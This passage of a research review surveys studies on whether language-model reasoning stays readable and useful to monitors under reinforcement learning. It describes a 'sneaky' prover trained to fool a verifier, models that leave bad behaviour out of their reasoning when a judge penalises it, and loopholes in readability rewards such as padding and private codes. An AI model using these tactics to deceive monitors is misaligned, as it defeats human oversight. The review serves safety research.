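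In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) aimed for solutions people can check. They first trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model began solving each question in several ways, and its solutions later became "largely unintelligible", though the answers were still right. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether solutions were valid.

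Their alternative adds a much smaller model, the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The solver then trains in two roles, set by its prompt. In the helpful role it has to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it has to write convincing wrong ones. A new verifier trains on examples from both roles, which makes it harder to fool, and the cycle repeats.

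The helpful role's reward depends on how the verifier's score compares with the average for the same problem:

| Solution | Score 0.5 above average | Score below average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong | −0.5 | −1 |

A correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than a wrong but convincing one. Like the format rule on DAC-RL's conquering stage, this penalises correct solutions for how they are written, which probably accounts for some of the lost accuracy. However, a version that put correctness first trained less well.

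By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the starting model's, and the solver had become substantially more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". They concede that the gap may overstate the necessary loss, partly because they could have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when its solutions were more readable.

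The verifier's size also mattered. The method worked with verifiers that had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the solver's compute. Training was unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range, and solutions were accurate but hard to read when the verifier was as large as the solver. These results come from one fairly easy set of problems.

### Whether readable reasoning survives reinforcement learning

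More recent experiments have had mixed results. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks with an outcome reward. To measure causal influence, they cut the reasoning off at each token and compared the final answer's probability at that point with its probability after the full reasoning. They also measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the reasoning and asking GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the question and once without. They counted the reasoning as sufficient if the two replies agreed.

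Causal influence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a matrix manipulation task, for example, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

The likely reason is that many of these tasks don't need written reasoning. Where both measures ended low, models trained to answer directly finished about 5 points higher on average than models trained to reason. Where either measure ended high, the models trained to reason finished 18 points higher. Outcome rewards therefore seem to preserve meaningful reasoning mainly when the model needs it, so they do little for a reader who wants to check an answer the model could give directly.

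On eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues gave the model a small warm start by first training it on 64 written explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini. After reinforcement learning, sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 without the warm start, and causal influence reached about 0.4 instead of 0.05. Accuracy also tended to end higher with more explanations. This suggests that readability and accuracy don't always conflict, at least when the model also learns a better way to solve the problem from the readable examples.

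Training data also affects how informative a model's reasoning is to a monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that reasoning becomes more informative early in reinforcement learning. They found that this gain depends strongly on diverse data and instruction-following examples, and that better reasoning scores don't imply more transparent reasoning. They attribute the gain mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to the model relying more on its reasoning.

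Training a model to be brief removes some of what a reader needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning and had another model rate the reasoning's legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. They combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, so perfect legibility with a coverage of 2 gives √(4 × 2), or about 2.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the average combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 in 200 training steps. The loss is modest, but an average can hide individual cases where the model left out the step a checker needed.

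More accurate models don't necessarily produce reasoning that is easier to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 open models, 84,396 traces in all, and measured how often they could finish the problem. A model's accuracy correlated at −0.39 with how useful its reasoning was to the weaker models. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 on usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first and was also among the most accurate, so a model can do well on both. The models differ in much more than their reinforcement learning, so the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

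OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture let models do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning looks like. They describe their measures of these two abilities as imperfect proxies.

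### Readable steps that changed nothing

A reader may understand every step of a model's reasoning without being able to tell which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The first remark had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer. The second led the model to a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

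Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by measurement noise. A model trained for this task did much better on wrong answers than on right ones.

A step with no measured effect may still be necessary. If the model would add two numbers correctly in every restart, writing out the sum doesn't change its chance of success, even though it may need to do the sum. Du and colleagues also found that with thinking mode on, a small Qwen model was likely to succeed from the first step on many more problems. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but each restart includes all the reasoning that follows, so the result shows only that this reasoning reliably succeeds. Forcing an immediate answer, as Yu and colleagues did, is a better test of whether the model needs the reasoning.

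### Rewarding how reasoning looks

If reinforcement learning doesn't keep the reasoning readable, developers can have a judge reward readability. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the main objection, which is that optimising the reasoning directly may make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its decision. The judge sees only the text, so if it penalises signs of bad behaviour, the model can earn the same reward by behaving better or by leaving the behaviour out of its reasoning. Experiments have found that the reasoning can look better while the bad behaviour continues.

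The risk should be smaller for a reward that does not depend on what the reasoning reveals, such as DeepSeek's language reward. Yu and colleagues also avoided judging content directly. They added a measure of either sufficiency or causal influence to the outcome reward. Both measures improved, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

Each of these rewards still has a loophole. A model can raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore checked the results with a stricter version of the score that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. Their formula also doesn't compare the other model's replies with the model's own answer, so reasoning that clearly pointed to a different answer could still pass. Causal influence averages over every token, which rewards delay. If the chance of the final answer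 jumps from 10% to 90% halfway through the reasoning, the score is about 0.18. Adding padding so that the jump comes nine-tenths of the way through would raise it to about 0.33.

Anwar and colleagues reward reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable, without using a monitor. For output o and reasoning z on a problem x, the reward is

[log π(o | x, z) − log(average of π(o | x, z_k))] / length of o

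where the average covers the reasoning from every rollout for that problem. Suppose two rollouts give different one-token answers, each with a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other's. The average is 0.5, so each earns ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the reasoning made no difference to the answer, both would earn zero.

Reasoning that only stated the answer would also earn a high reward, so the formula alone doesn't require useful steps. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning. This is meant to make it harder for the model to develop a private code.

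On the science questions, the method recovered 56% of the readability score that the shortened model had lost, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score. It also made hidden misbehaviour easier to detect in models whose reasoning had become less revealing. When Anwar and colleagues applied it to the original, unshortened model, the reasoning grew from about 71 sentences to as many as 115.

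Kirchner and colleagues also suggest letting one model reason in any way and having a second turn the result into an explanation for people. This would remove the pressure on the first model's reasoning and might avoid the loss of accuracy. A reader could use the explanation to check a proof, but it wouldn't show how the first model found the answer.
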